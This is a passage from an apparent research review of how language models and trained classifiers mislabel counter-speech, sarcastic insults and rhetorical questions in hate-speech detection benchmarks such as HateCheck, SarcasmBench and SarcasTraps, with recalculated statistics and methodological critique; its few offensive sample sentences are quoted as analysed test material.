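Dragomir concludes that definitions with explicit exceptions help the model take context into account, but the table only partly supports this. The Reddit-inspired definition gave the best results on quoted hate, although it doesn't mention quotation, while the restrictive and Meta-inspired definitions explicitly exempt such sentences and scored lower. Some of the improvement probably came from Llama 3 flagging less overall, because the restrictive and Reddit-inspired definitions also made it miss the most hate. Llama 3's accuracy on hateful slurs fell from 0.95 with the basic definition to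 0.85 with the Reddit-inspired one.

Comparing the basic and Meta-inspired definitions largely avoids this problem. Llama 3 missed almost the same number of hateful sentences under both (84 and 85), but its accuracy on quoted hate rose from 0.03 to 0.16 and on referenced hate from 0.13 to 0.27. Meta's exception therefore seems to have helped, though Llama 3 still flagged five out of six denouncements that the policy would allow.

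Qwen 2.5 did somewhat better, with overall accuracy ranging from 0.81 under the Croatian definition to 0.89 under the Reddit-inspired one. It did best on counter-speech under the restrictive definition, scoring 0.47 for quoted hate and 0.48 for referenced hate, but it then missed 183 hateful sentences, compared with 89 under the Reddit-inspired definition.

The Croatian definition affected the two models in opposite ways. Llama 3 flagged more harmless sentences than under any other definition, while Qwen flagged the fewest and missed 469 hateful ones. A platform therefore can't assume that a change to its policy text will affect different models in the same way.

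Some of Qwen's 469 misses may have been correct. Dragomir kept HateCheck's original labels for all seven definitions, and a sentence such as "I'd rather die than date [group]" is insulting but arguably doesn't incite anyone to hatred. The theoretical definition causes a bigger problem because it excludes gender. HateCheck spreads its hateful sentences about evenly over seven groups, so more than 300 of them attack women, and a model that followed this definition would have to label all of those as not hateful. Llama 3 missed only 96 hateful sentences in total, and it could reach an accuracy of 0.84 under this definition only because it mostly ignored the exclusion.

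The scores for counter-speech don't have this flaw, since a sentence that condemns an insult isn't hate speech under any of the seven definitions. Counter-speech also accounts for most of the sentences that each model mislabelled under every definition. Llama 3 mislabelled 355 such sentences, including 105 of the 173 denouncements that quote hate and 90 of the 141 that refer to it. Qwen mislabelled 228, including 81 that quote hate and 54 that refer to it.

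Dragomir infers that both models often detect hateful expressions rather than hateful meaning. This fits their results on quoted hate but is too strong as a general account of Llama 3. That model used the surrounding words well enough to correctly classify between half and two-thirds of the negated sentences and nearly all abuse directed at objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower."

### Counter-speech written by people

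HateCheck's denouncements are short and formulaic. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) instead used replies that human experts had written to hateful statements. One begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The replies mention hateful claims without endorsing them, which philosophers distinguish from using them.

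The models first judged whether a text used hateful language or only mentioned it, and then, in a separate task, whether it was hate speech. In the first task, GPT-4, a model from 2023, mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. In the second, it labelled only 9% of the replies hate speech but missed 20% of the hateful statements. GPT-3.5 flagged 11% of the replies, and Perspective's identity-attack score flagged 21%.

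These error rates are much lower than those of the small models on HateCheck. GPT-4 was a stronger model, but the texts also differed. Across the whole collection, which included replies to misinformation, the longest string of words that a reply shared with the original statement averaged only 3.4 words. Most replies therefore repeated only a fragment of the statement, whereas a HateCheck denouncement often contains a complete hateful sentence.

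Gligorić and colleagues argue that confusing use with mention causes models to flag counter-speech. Across the hate speech and misinformation data combined, GPT-4 flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 5% of the others. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a reply that is hard to interpret could cause errors both in telling use from mention and in detecting hate or misinformation. GPT-4 also left 84% of the replies it had mistaken for uses unflagged, so it often avoided the second error despite making the first.

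An experiment with the prompt provides better evidence. When the team explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step, the share of counter-speech it flagged as hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. The share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. GPT-4 could evidently recognise most mentions once the prompt explained the distinction.

The effect of quotation marks is less certain. GPT-4 flagged 2 of the 7 replies that contained them (29%) and 6 of the 83 that didn't (7%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Replies to misinformation showed a similar gap (25% against 10%), which was statistically significant. The team suggests that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language. If so, the language could be responsible for the flags, not the punctuation.

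Errors also varied with the group under discussion. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people but only 1% of those that defended women.

Commercial moderation services had similar problems. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including Perspective. The services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed hate expressed in coded language.

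### Other languages and machine-written tests

Researchers have since adapted HateCheck to other languages. An early version, Multilingual HateCheck, covered several widely spoken languages, and SGHateCheck covered four used in Singapore. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted translations of 655 English templates, and native speakers corrected them. The team kept 13,579 sentences on which three native speakers all agreed.

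Translation meant dropping some functions. For example, the new languages had no suitable equivalents for the reclaimed slurs, so results for those can't be compared across languages. Local experts also chose which groups to include, such as people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam.

Ng and colleagues found the same failure on counter-speech when they tested twelve language models. Accuracy was generally lowest on the two functions in which the writer quotes or refers to hate to condemn it. Explicit threats and slurs were among the easiest. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had the best overall F1 in every language, ranging from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian on a scale of 0 to 100. After the team fine-tuned the open models on hate speech from social media, Gemma scored higher than o3 in some languages, including Thai and Vietnamese.

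The team also had a language model write 19,802 additional test sentences, using the validated ones as examples. These were longer and more colloquial than the templates, but in a sample that native speakers checked, between 47% and 70% of them, depending on the language, tested the function they were meant to test. A score on machine-written "counter-speech" may therefore partly reflect sentences that aren't counter-speech. This weakens the main advantage of a functional test, which is knowing what each sentence tests.

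### Models from 2026

Newer models do much better on the English sentences. Wang and Song (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026 for *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless ones passed, was between 0.953 and 0.966.

MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 denouncements that quote hate, an accuracy of 0.84. Llama 3 had reached 0.34 with its most favourable definition. Wang and Song don't report accuracy on these denouncements for the other three models, but the models' overall scores limit how many they could have wrongly flagged. The lowest balanced accuracy of the three, 0.959, allows for at most 95 wrongly flagged sentences out of 1,165. Even if all 95 were denouncements that quote hate, the model would have correctly left 45%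 of such denouncements unflagged.

The true figures are probably much higher. Only 26 sentences were misclassified by all four models, and 24 of these were abuse aimed at individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." These are labelled harmless in HateCheck because they don't attack a protected group, although many people would call them offensive. At most two of the 26 were denouncements, so almost every denouncement was labelled correctly by at least one model.

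The results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are therefore a poor guide to how current models perform. Size may explain some of the difference, but the newer models also differed in training and prompt, and nobody has separated these causes.

MiniMax appears to have detected the quotation in the sentences it still mislabeled. Its explanations described each sentence as quoting someone, but justified the flag on the grounds that the sentence repeated a derogatory phrase. Some of Llama 3's errors may have had the same cause, but the thesis has only labels for that model. A model's explanation doesn't necessarily reveal what produced its label, but MiniMax's explanations suggest a strict rule against repeating hateful phrases, which a clearer policy might change.

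Reclaimed slurs still caused some errors. GLM wrongly flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, 8 of which contained reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has only 19 sentences with reclaimed slurs for that group, so GLM got roughly two in five of them wrong.

### What short test sentences can show

Wang and Song used 421 templates that HateCheck fills in with all seven groups. Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but passed the same sentence about women, classifying it as personal dislike of an individual. Across the hateful templates, it missed attacks on women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same attacks on other groups. Since only the group name varied, it must have caused the gap. With ordinary posts, the gap might instead have arisen because people insult women in subtler language.

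Wang and Song also added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women shrank only to 6.7 points, a statistically insignificant change. It doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more attacks on immigrants than before; its stated reason was that the definition didn't list them. As in the thesis, a model can be marked wrong for following the definition it was given.

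HateCheck also provides less evidence than its number of sentences suggests. Its 140 hateful questions apparently come from 20 templates, each repeated with seven different group names. A model that misreads one template will probably get several sentences wrong, so small differences between models mean little.

HateCheck can't measure how often an error would occur on a platform, because Röttger and colleagues chose how many sentences to write for each function. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and a detector flags 90% of them, 90% of posts that quote hate to condemn it, and nothing else. It would correctly flag 90 posts, but the number it wrongly flagged would depend on how many posts quoted hate to condemn it.

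| Posts that quote hate to condemn it | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 25 | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

A functional test can supply the 90%, but the first column has to come from a sample of real posts. That column would probably differ greatly between a gardening forum and one where people document harassment.

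A high score is also weaker evidence than a low one. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a functional test shows only that the test didn't find a particular weakness. The sentences have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. The denouncements are also unusually clear. "Deeply hurtful" makes the writer's opinion plain, while in the post about the bus, only "Nobody said a word" hints at what the writer thinks of the man's remark.

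HateCheck also has no test for sentences that quote hate in order to agree with it. A detector that labelled every sentence containing quotation marks as non-hateful would get a perfect score on the quoted denouncements, but it would also miss "'Immigrants are scum.' Finally, someone said it."

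## Benchmark studies of sarcastic posts

HateCheck doesn't cover sarcasm, so researchers who study sarcasm mostly use collections of real posts. Most of their benchmarks test only whether a system can detect sarcasm, and far fewer studies examine whether a sarcastic post is offensive.

### How sarcasm datasets get their labels

The easiest way to label sarcasm is to rely on hashtags. *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018) describes a dataset of tweets containing #sarcasm or #not. It includes only tweets that ended with the tag, to exclude those that merely talked about sarcasm. The tags had to be removed before classification because they would have revealed the label.

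This method can produce tens of thousands of examples, but any sarcastic tweet without a tag may be labelled "non-sarcastic". Tagged sarcasm may also be unrepresentative of sarcasm in general. Frenda, Cignarella and colleagues, in *The unbearable hurtfulness of sarcasm*, review analyses of English tweets which found that those tagged #sarcasm contained more positive words, while those tagged #irony expressed more anger, fear and disgust. Training data drawn from #sarcasm tweets will therefore contain plenty of mock praise and perhaps little open scorn.

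Other teams ask outside annotators to judge each post. Their labels record perceived sarcasm, meaning whether readers thought the writer was being sarcastic. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023) points out that annotators have to notice an aggressive tone and work out what the writer intended, and that the use of sarcasm varies between cultures.

Only writers know for certain what they intended. Oprea and Magdy therefore built iSarcasm (2020) from tweets labelled for sarcasm by the people who wrote them. A later dataset, iSarcasmEval, also uses writers' own labels and adds a non-sarcastic rephrasing of each sarcastic text.

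Readers may mistake sincere praise for sarcasm, or dry mockery for a compliment. A 2024 benchmark, for example, labels "i love doing laundry" sarcastic and "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" non-sarcastic. All three LLMs whose answers the benchmark's paper lists got the second text wrong, but many people would surely have made the same mistake.

A detector's score therefore measures different things depending on how the posts were labelled. With hashtag labels, it measures how well the detector predicts whether the writer added a sarcasm hashtag. With labels from outside annotators, it measures agreement with readers. With labels from the writers themselves, it measures how well the detector recovers an intention that the text may not reveal. Datasets labelled by outside annotators are the closest match to offensive-language datasets, whose labels also come mostly from readers.

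### SarcasmBench

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven LLMs, all now obsolete, on six existing English datasets. The models included GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and several with 6 to 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompt asked whether a text was sarcastic and allowed only the answers "sarcastic" and "non-sarcastic". The team tried it without examples, with two labelled examples similar to the text, and with instructions to reason step by step. The step-by-step instructions usually lowered GPT-4's scores.

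The table shows how GPT-4 scored on four of the datasets when given no examples. The shares of sarcastic texts were calculated from the published scores, and the last column gives the F1 score a program would get by labeling every text sarcastic.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Sarcastic share of test set | GPT-4 Turbo F1 | F1 of always answering "sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh (tweets) | Hashtags | 50% | 82.2 | 67 |
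| SemEval 2018 (tweets) | Hashtags, then annotators | 40% | 76.5 | 57 |
| IAC-V1 (online debates) | Outside annotators | 59% | 78.7 | 75 |
| iSarcasmEval (short texts) | Authors | 13% | 39.8 | 23 |

GPT-4's second-highest score, on the debates, is only four points above what it would get by always giving the same answer. Its score on author-labelled texts is less than half its score on hashtag-labelled tweets, which seems to show that intended sarcasm is much harder to detect.

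Most of that gap probably comes from the low share of sarcastic texts in iSarcasmEval. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4's F1 on iSarcasmEval was 52.3. The published precision and recall imply that it found 34 of the 38 sarcastic texts and wrongly flagged 58 of the other 261. On a test set with equal numbers of sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 85, slightly higher than GPT-4's score on the hashtag tweets. These scores therefore don't show that author labels are harder to predict, though they may be.

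Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs do worse than smaller models trained on each dataset, such as RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The comparison seems to mix two measures. The LLMs' F1 scores are for the sarcastic class alone, while several of the trained models' F1 scores are lower than both their precision and their recall, which is possible only if the scores are averages over both classes. RoBERTa scored 63.5 on iSarcasmEval. GPT-4's macro-F1 with two examples, calculated from the counts above, is about 70.

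Accuracy avoids this problem. Given two examples, GPT-4 was right more often than RoBERTa on IAC-V1 (73.3% against 70.1%) and iSarcasmEval (79.3% against 78.9%), and less often on IAC-V2, a second set of debates (74.5% against 80.7%). But a program that labeled every iSarcasmEval post as not sarcastic would have been right 87% of the time.

The paper's discussion of errors describes GPT-4 as leaning towards "non-sarcastic", but the results tables show the opposite, with high recall and many false alarms. Some smaller models could barely tell sarcastic texts from non-sarcastic ones. Llama 3 8B found all 38 sarcastic texts in iSarcasmEval by flagging nearly everything, but only three when the prompt included two examples.

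### People and language models on the same sentences

In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people, mostly academics working in 18 European countries, to rate 25 sentences from 1 (not sarcastic) to 5 (overly sarcastic). Seven LLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, rated the same sentences in August 2024. The study used other sets of 25 sentences for sentiment, political leaning and emotional intensity.

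The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e that random pairing of the ratings would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The people and the LLMs each had an alpha of only 0.25 for sarcasm, compared with 0.95 for sentiment. Bojić and colleagues conclude that both groups struggled with sarcasm.

However, alpha also falls when the sentences resemble each other. The sarcasm sentences leaned sarcastic, with an average human rating of 3.75, and their ratings covered a narrower range than those for sentiment. This makes D_e small, so even modest disagreement produces a low alpha. If the published standard deviations cover all the ratings, multiplying each by √(1 − α) gives a rough estimate of how far people differed on the same sentence.

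| What people rated | Alpha | Standard deviation of all ratings | Estimated spread on one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 1.60 | 0.36 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

By this estimate, people disagreed about sarcasm slightly less than about political leaning. The same calculation for the LLMs gives 0.71 for sarcasm and 0.77 for political leaning. Sarcasm still caused much more disagreement than sentiment, which isn't surprising given sentences like "You've really outdone yourself this time." The team counted it as overtly sarcastic, but a proud teacher could say it sincerely.

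The ratings also had no answer key, so they can't be used to judge whether the people or the models were right. The team deliberately left out offensive sentences, so the results provide little evidence about sarcastic insults.

### Newer models and clearer sarcasm

Models from 2025 detect sarcasm very well when the text itself contains the evidence for it. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 inexpensive LLMs in September 2025 on 1,000 invented posts about academic research. The models had to classify each post as sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, a neutral question or a statement about procedure.

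GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. In one, the writer is thrilled by the robustness of a finding that holds "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". A reader who knows that a robust finding shouldn't depend on one participant can recognise the sarcasm without knowing anything about the writer. Only 12 of the 59 models recognised it, and the rest labelled the post genuine praise.

Half of the 1,000 posts formed a harder set of sarcastic critiques that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread.

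| Model | Hard sarcasm recognised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% |

A model could score 100% on this set by calling everything sarcastic, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a macro-F1 of 0.992 on the other 500 posts, which were split equally among all five categories. On those 500, the 59 models on average recognised 52% of the sarcastic posts and at least 93% of the posts in each of the other categories. An average over many models, including small and old ones, would badly understate what the best of them could do.

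The labelling process makes the task easier than real moderation. A post entered the benchmark only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and Haman then checked the labels himself. The benchmark therefore leaves out sarcasm that the three models labelled differently. Sarcasm that a language model wrote to illustrate a category may also be easier to recognise than a person's dry sarcasm.

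*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from model size. In the study, 211 students and several LLMs rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or positive. One of the sarcastic sentences was "I love your shirt, for now". GPT-4's average ratings followed the students' fairly closely, and Llama 3.2 3B's followed them least closely. The team also compared which pairs of sentences got similar ratings. On this measure, Gemma models with 27 and 31 billion parameters were about as close to the students as one with 9 billion. The measure covers many aspects of a sentence besides sarcasm, so this result doesn't conflict with the large differences Haman found between models.

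Published sarcasm benchmarks don't yet seem to cover the strongest models of late 2026. Judging by the 2025 results, those models are unlikely to miss much sarcasm of the "participant 12" kind. But a benchmark of isolated texts can't show whether they recognise sarcasm that depends on who is writing.

### Headlines in mixed Hindi and English

*Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, February 2026) appears to show much weaker performance. Majumder and Sen tested Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi 4 on sarcasm in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Llama 3.1, with examples in its prompt, was the most accurate LLM at 62%. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that they trained for the task, reached 84%.

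The texts were headlines rather than social media posts. They came from *The Onion*, a satirical website, and the news site HuffPost, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had translated them into Hinglish. The labels depended only on the source, so every *Onion* headline counted as sarcastic. One of these, in the original English, is "Visiting parents do their best to praise son's new apartment", which is satire but which an LLM could reasonably classify as not sarcastic. DistilBERT could learn what *Onion* headlines look like because it was trained on 18,760 headlines from the same two sites and then on 2,342 Hinglish ones. The LLMs were given only the word "sarcasm" and at most a few examples.

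Mixing the languages explains only part of the LLMs' errors. Phi 4, the most accurate LLM on the original English headlines, classified 69% of them correctly without examples, compared with 60% of the translations. The models also made different kinds of error. Phi 4 wrongly labelled 73% of the HuffPost headlines sarcastic, whereas Llama 3.1 with examples missed 60% of the *Onion* ones.

Majumder and Sen report that the LLMs' errors often involved offensive or sensitive vocabulary, including slang and references to violence, and that the models repeatedly misclassified headlines mentioning politicians. The models may have treated hostile or political language as a sign of sarcasm. For example, a real news headline about a man accused of urinating on a police officer after shouting "fuck Trump" was labelled "sarcastic".

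This is weak evidence, because the paper gives no counts. Political headlines are common on both sites, and a model that mislabels 73% of all HuffPost headlines will mislabel many political ones regardless of their vocabulary. The examples also come from a table whose caption attributes the errors to DistilBERT.

Machine translation may also remove a clue to sarcasm. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerian writers can mark a remark as sarcastic by switching from Standard English into Pidgin. Gemini placed the language switches in the Hinglish headlines, so they are not evidence of the original writer's attitude.

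### One sarcastic insult, step by step

Recognising sarcasm is only part of recognising a sarcastic insult. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) gives an example from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users write short entries under a shared title. Under the title "The invasion of Caddebostan Beach by Syrians", one entry calls the refugees "our brothers", says the war has tired them out, and asks whether they shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. The annotators labelled it both sarcastic and hateful.

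A detector first has to work out the literal meaning, which is sympathetic. A word list would not flag it, and a classifier that has learned to associate "brothers" with friendliness might give it a low offensiveness score. Slang or misspelling could also make the detector fail at this stage.

Next, the detector has to identify the entry as insincere. The warm entry clashes with the word "invasion" in the title, but not with the facts in the usual sense, since Syrians really did flee a war. A detector that receives only the entry therefore lacks the best clue. One that also receives the title may still classify the entry as a sincere reply to a hostile title, which it would be if a refugee charity had written the same words.

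The detector must then identify whether the writer's sarcasm is affectionate, as when friends tease each other, or contemptuous. This requires some knowledge of Turkish politics, because the entry seems to echo the religious language of brotherhood that politicians have used to defend the refugees' presence.

Finally, it must identify the target. The writer could be mocking the refugees, the politicians who welcomed them, or the people who complain about an invasion. Only contempt for the refugees makes the entry hate speech. Frenda and colleagues quote an Italian tweet whose target is even harder to identify, translated here: "we're handing Italy over to foreigners..... ThankYouState". The sarcastic thanks are aimed at the state, and criticising a government isn't hate speech, but the complaint presents foreigners as a threat.

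A model that gets the first two steps right would score perfectly on SarcasmBench but could still misjudge whether a post is offensive. A detector can also reach the right label without any of the four steps. If most training posts about "invasions" by foreigners were hateful, it may flag the title alone, without recognising any sarcasm.

### Tests of sarcastic hate

Frenda and colleagues studied how sarcasm and hostility go together in IronITA, a collection of Italian tweets. Annotators had marked each tweet as ironic or not, and each ironic tweet as sarcastic or not. Some tweets came from a corpus of hate speech about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. The sarcastic tweets tended to contain hurtful language. The team also examined the errors of the best systems from a 2018 contest and found that hostility led the systems to classify tweets as ironic or sarcastic. Sarcasm in these tweets was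 thus often less disguised than the mock praise typical of tweets tagged #sarcasm.

Metin and Keküllüoğlu tested hate detection itself. Three native speakers of Turkish labelled 479 entries about Greeks, about Jews and Israelis, or about immigrants and refugees, for sarcasm and, separately, for hate speech. For sarcastic entries, the annotators first worked out what the writer meant and then judged whether that meaning was hateful. Their agreement before discussion, measured by alpha, was 0.66 for sarcasm and 0.76 for hate speech.

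| | Sarcastic | Not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 94 | 154 |
| Not hateful | 107 | 124 |

One harmless sarcastic entry answers the question of whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world with "Minibus drivers and taxi drivers rule the world."

The researchers trained BERTurk (a Turkish BERT) and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa as classifiers on two older Turkish hate-speech datasets. They also prompted GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B with a definition of hate speech. The trained classifiers found a smaller share of hate speech when it was sarcastic. The two LLMs kept a higher recall, but their precision fell substantially on sarcastic entries, so a larger share of their flags were wrong.

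Part of that fall would occur even if sarcasm had no effect, because 47% of the sarcastic entries are hateful, compared with 55% of the others. A detector that caught 90% of hateful entries and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless ones would have a precision of 80% on the sarcastic entries and 85% on the others. A substantial fall suggests that the LLMs also flagged harmless sarcasm more readily than other harmless entries. The titles may have contributed, since Metin and Keküllüoğlu chose ones likely to attract hostility, and a joke probably looks worse under a hostile title than it does alone.

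Another possible source of evidence is the Implicit Hate Corpus, which ElSherief and colleagues introduced in 2021. It sorts implicitly hateful tweets into types, one of which is irony. A model that scores low at identifying irony may still recognise that the tweets are hateful but assign them to another type. For example, a tweet that uses a stereotype to joke about a group could fit under irony or under stereotypes.

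### Missed sarcasm and missed offence

It is tempting to conclude that detectors miss sarcastic insults because they miss the sarcasm. That holds only if recognising the sarcasm changes what a detector does. Let d be the share of sarcastic insults whose sarcasm a detector recognises, a the share of these that it flags as offensive, and b the share that it flags among the rest. Its recall on sarcastic insults is then

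R = d × a + (1 − d) × b

Better sarcasm detection raises R only if a is greater than b. Suppose that three invented detectors each recognise 60% of the sarcasm.

| Detector | a | b | R when d = 0.6 | R when d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the insult once it sees the sarcasm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Often excuses sarcasm as a joke | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Flags hostile topics either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

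Perfect sarcasm detection would greatly help the first detector but do almost nothing for the second, which needs a clearer policy on jokes. Nor would it help the third detector find more insults. The third detector's weakness is that it will probably flag harmless sarcasm about the same topics.

The Turkish results suggest that trained classifiers and large language models fail on sarcasm in different ways. The trained classifiers missed more hate when it was sarcastic, as the argument implies, and the fine-tuned classifiers' errors on Arabic comments about women were consistent with this. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, however, mostly had trouble with harmless sarcasm. They may have flagged posts for their topic without detecting the sarcasm, or detected it and treated it as aimed at the group. There is little sign that they often labelled hate as harmless joking, because that would have lowered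 their recall.

Frenda, Patti and Rosso (2023) provide better evidence for the argument in *When Sarcasm Hurts*. They gave a hate-speech detector information about sarcasm, and its performance on Italian tweets about minorities improved, beating the best earlier results. This improvement would be expected if missed sarcasm had been causing errors.

Another possible explanation is that sarcasm and hurtful language tend to occur together. In the IronITA experiments, information about hurtful language improved sarcasm detection, so each helps to predict the other. If sarcastic tweets about minorities are hateful more often than other tweets about them, a detector could use sarcasm as a warning sign without working out what any tweet means. It would find more sarcastic hate, but it would also flag more people who use sarcasm to mock racists.

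Researchers could test these explanations by asking the same model whether each post is sarcastic and, separately, whether it is offensive, then estimating a and b. SarcasTraps already has human labels for both, but Metin and Keküllüoğlu asked the models only about hate. Even a large difference between a and b wouldn't prove causation, since posts with obvious sarcasm may also contain more obvious insults. A stronger test would be to tell the model that a post is sarcastic and check whether its answer about offence changes.

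## Error counts and internal probes for rhetorical questions

As with sarcasm, a detector may mistake a rhetorical question for a sincere one, or identify it as rhetorical and still misclassify the post. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who read a detector's errors and sorted them by type. More recently, other researchers have looked inside language models for the difference between rhetorical and sincere questions.

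### Counts of rhetorical errors

A Hitachi team entered the 2020 OffensEval contest with a BERT classifier backed by a word list. In *Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, Ravikiran, Muljibhai and colleagues (2020) classed 168 of the classifier's 306 errors (55%) as rhetorical tweets, far more than any other type.

All 306 errors were false positives. The system caught every offensive tweet in the test set, including any phrased as questions, but wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. One harmless tweet reads, "don't you just hate it when food is in the way of killing titans?" The team blames words such as "disgusting", which appeared in 21 of the 168 tweets, and "ugly", which appeared in 16. If so, the classifier is taking the same kind of shortcut as with swear words, but the words the team lists can account for at most 75 of the tweets.

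Gerritsen's (2025) master's thesis, *Exploring Implicit Abusive Speech Detection*, found errors in the other direction, with abusive tweets labelled harmless. Gerritsen tested Qwen2.5 on OLID's 860 test tweets, which other researchers had relabelled as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive. The prompt told the model to reason step by step and consider the target. Of the 72 implicitly abusive tweets, Qwen2.5 labelled 25 correctly, called 9 explicitly abusive and called 38 harmless. Gerritsen found rhetorical questions in 6 of those 38 (16%) and stereotypes or generalisations in 13.

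One of the six reads, "Awwww she is so stinking cute! How old is she now?" Gerritsen concedes that it could be a sincere compliment, so Qwen2.5's answer was reasonable. Another four rhetorical questions were among 35 explicitly abusive tweets that the model recognised as abusive but mislabelled as implicit abuse.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, trained RoBERTa to sort Reddit comments into hate, counter-speech and neutral. Rhetorical questions accounted for 27% of 200 errors they sampled, almost as many as negation. They also found that question marks were more common in counter-speech than in hate, often because the writer was asking a rhetorical question. A classifier could learn to treat a question mark as a sign of counter-speech. That would explain why the model labeled one hateful reply, in which the writer asks someone whether they get paid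 to be a dumbass, as counter-speech.

Rhetorical questions also appear in error analyses of related tasks. They made up 49% of 200 sampled errors in *Echoes of Discord* (2025), where a model predicted how hateful users would react to counter-speech. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models from Llama to GPT-5.2, lists them as one form of implied criticism that models often failed to detect.

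### What the counts leave out

These figures are not error rates, because they leave out the rhetorical questions among the posts that the detector labelled correctly.

Hitachi's published scores imply that the test set contained about 2,800 harmless tweets, but not how many of those were rhetorical questions. The table therefore covers three possible numbers.

| Harmless tweets that are rhetorical (assumed) | Rhetorical tweets wrongly flagged | Other tweets wrongly flagged |
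|---|---|---|
| 400 | 168 of 400 (42%) | 138 of 2,400 (6%) |
| 1,540 | 168 of 1,540 (11%) | 138 of 1,260 (11%) |
| 2,000 | 168 of 2,000 (8%) | 138 of 800 (17%) |

Rhetorical tweets had the higher error rate if they made up less than 55% of the harmless tweets. Their share was almost certainly below that, unless the team used the label very loosely, so the classifier probably wrongly flagged them more often than other harmless tweets. It is unclear whether it did so twice as often or seven times as often.

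Gerritsen's 16% is much less informative. If only one of the other 34 implicitly abusive tweets was a rhetorical question, Qwen2.5 called six out of seven rhetorical questions harmless (86%). If ten were, it called 6 out of 16 harmless (38%), which is better than its overall rate of 53%. Gerritsen notes that none of the six implicitly abusive tweets the model recognised under all three prompts was a rhetorical question. But even if 16% of all the implicitly abusive tweets were rhetorical questions, there would be a 36% chance of finding none among six. The thesis also doesn't report how many of the 109 harmless tweets that Qwen2.5 called abusive were rhetorical questions.

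One more number is enough to fix this. If a type of post makes up a share s of the relevant posts and a share e of the errors, its error rate exceeds that of the other posts by a factor of

e(1 − s) / (s(1 − e))

In *ParsHate*, implicit hate of all kinds makes up 7% of the hateful posts, but about 31% of the hate that a fine-tuned Llama 3 missed and 22% of the hate that GPT-5 missed. If implicit hate is also 7% of the hateful posts in the test set, Llama 3 missed it about six times as often as explicit hate, and GPT-5 nearly four times as often.

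Nobody seems to have published error counts for rhetorical questions in a sample of ordinary posts. The closest evidence is a test of BERT on contested tweets from MD-Agreement, which gave no sign that rhetorical questions are unusually hard.

### Overlap with sarcasm

Some errors that researchers attribute to rhetorical questions may be due to sarcasm. Oraby, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Are you serious?*, collected rhetorical questions from debate forums by selecting questions in the middle of a post that the writer immediately answers. Five crowdworkers judged each question together with its answer. A majority found sarcasm in 1,248 of 4,840 cases (25.8%), compared with an estimated 12% of debate-forum posts in general.

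The difference may partly reflect how the posts were selected. The 4,840 cases include posts from an earlier project, apparently 851 sarcastic ones and 851 others that the team chose to balance them. If the other 3,138 were all new, only 397 of them (13%) were sarcastic, which is about the forum average. The rule also leaves out questions that end a post, such as "Has anyone from that country ever done an honest day's work?"

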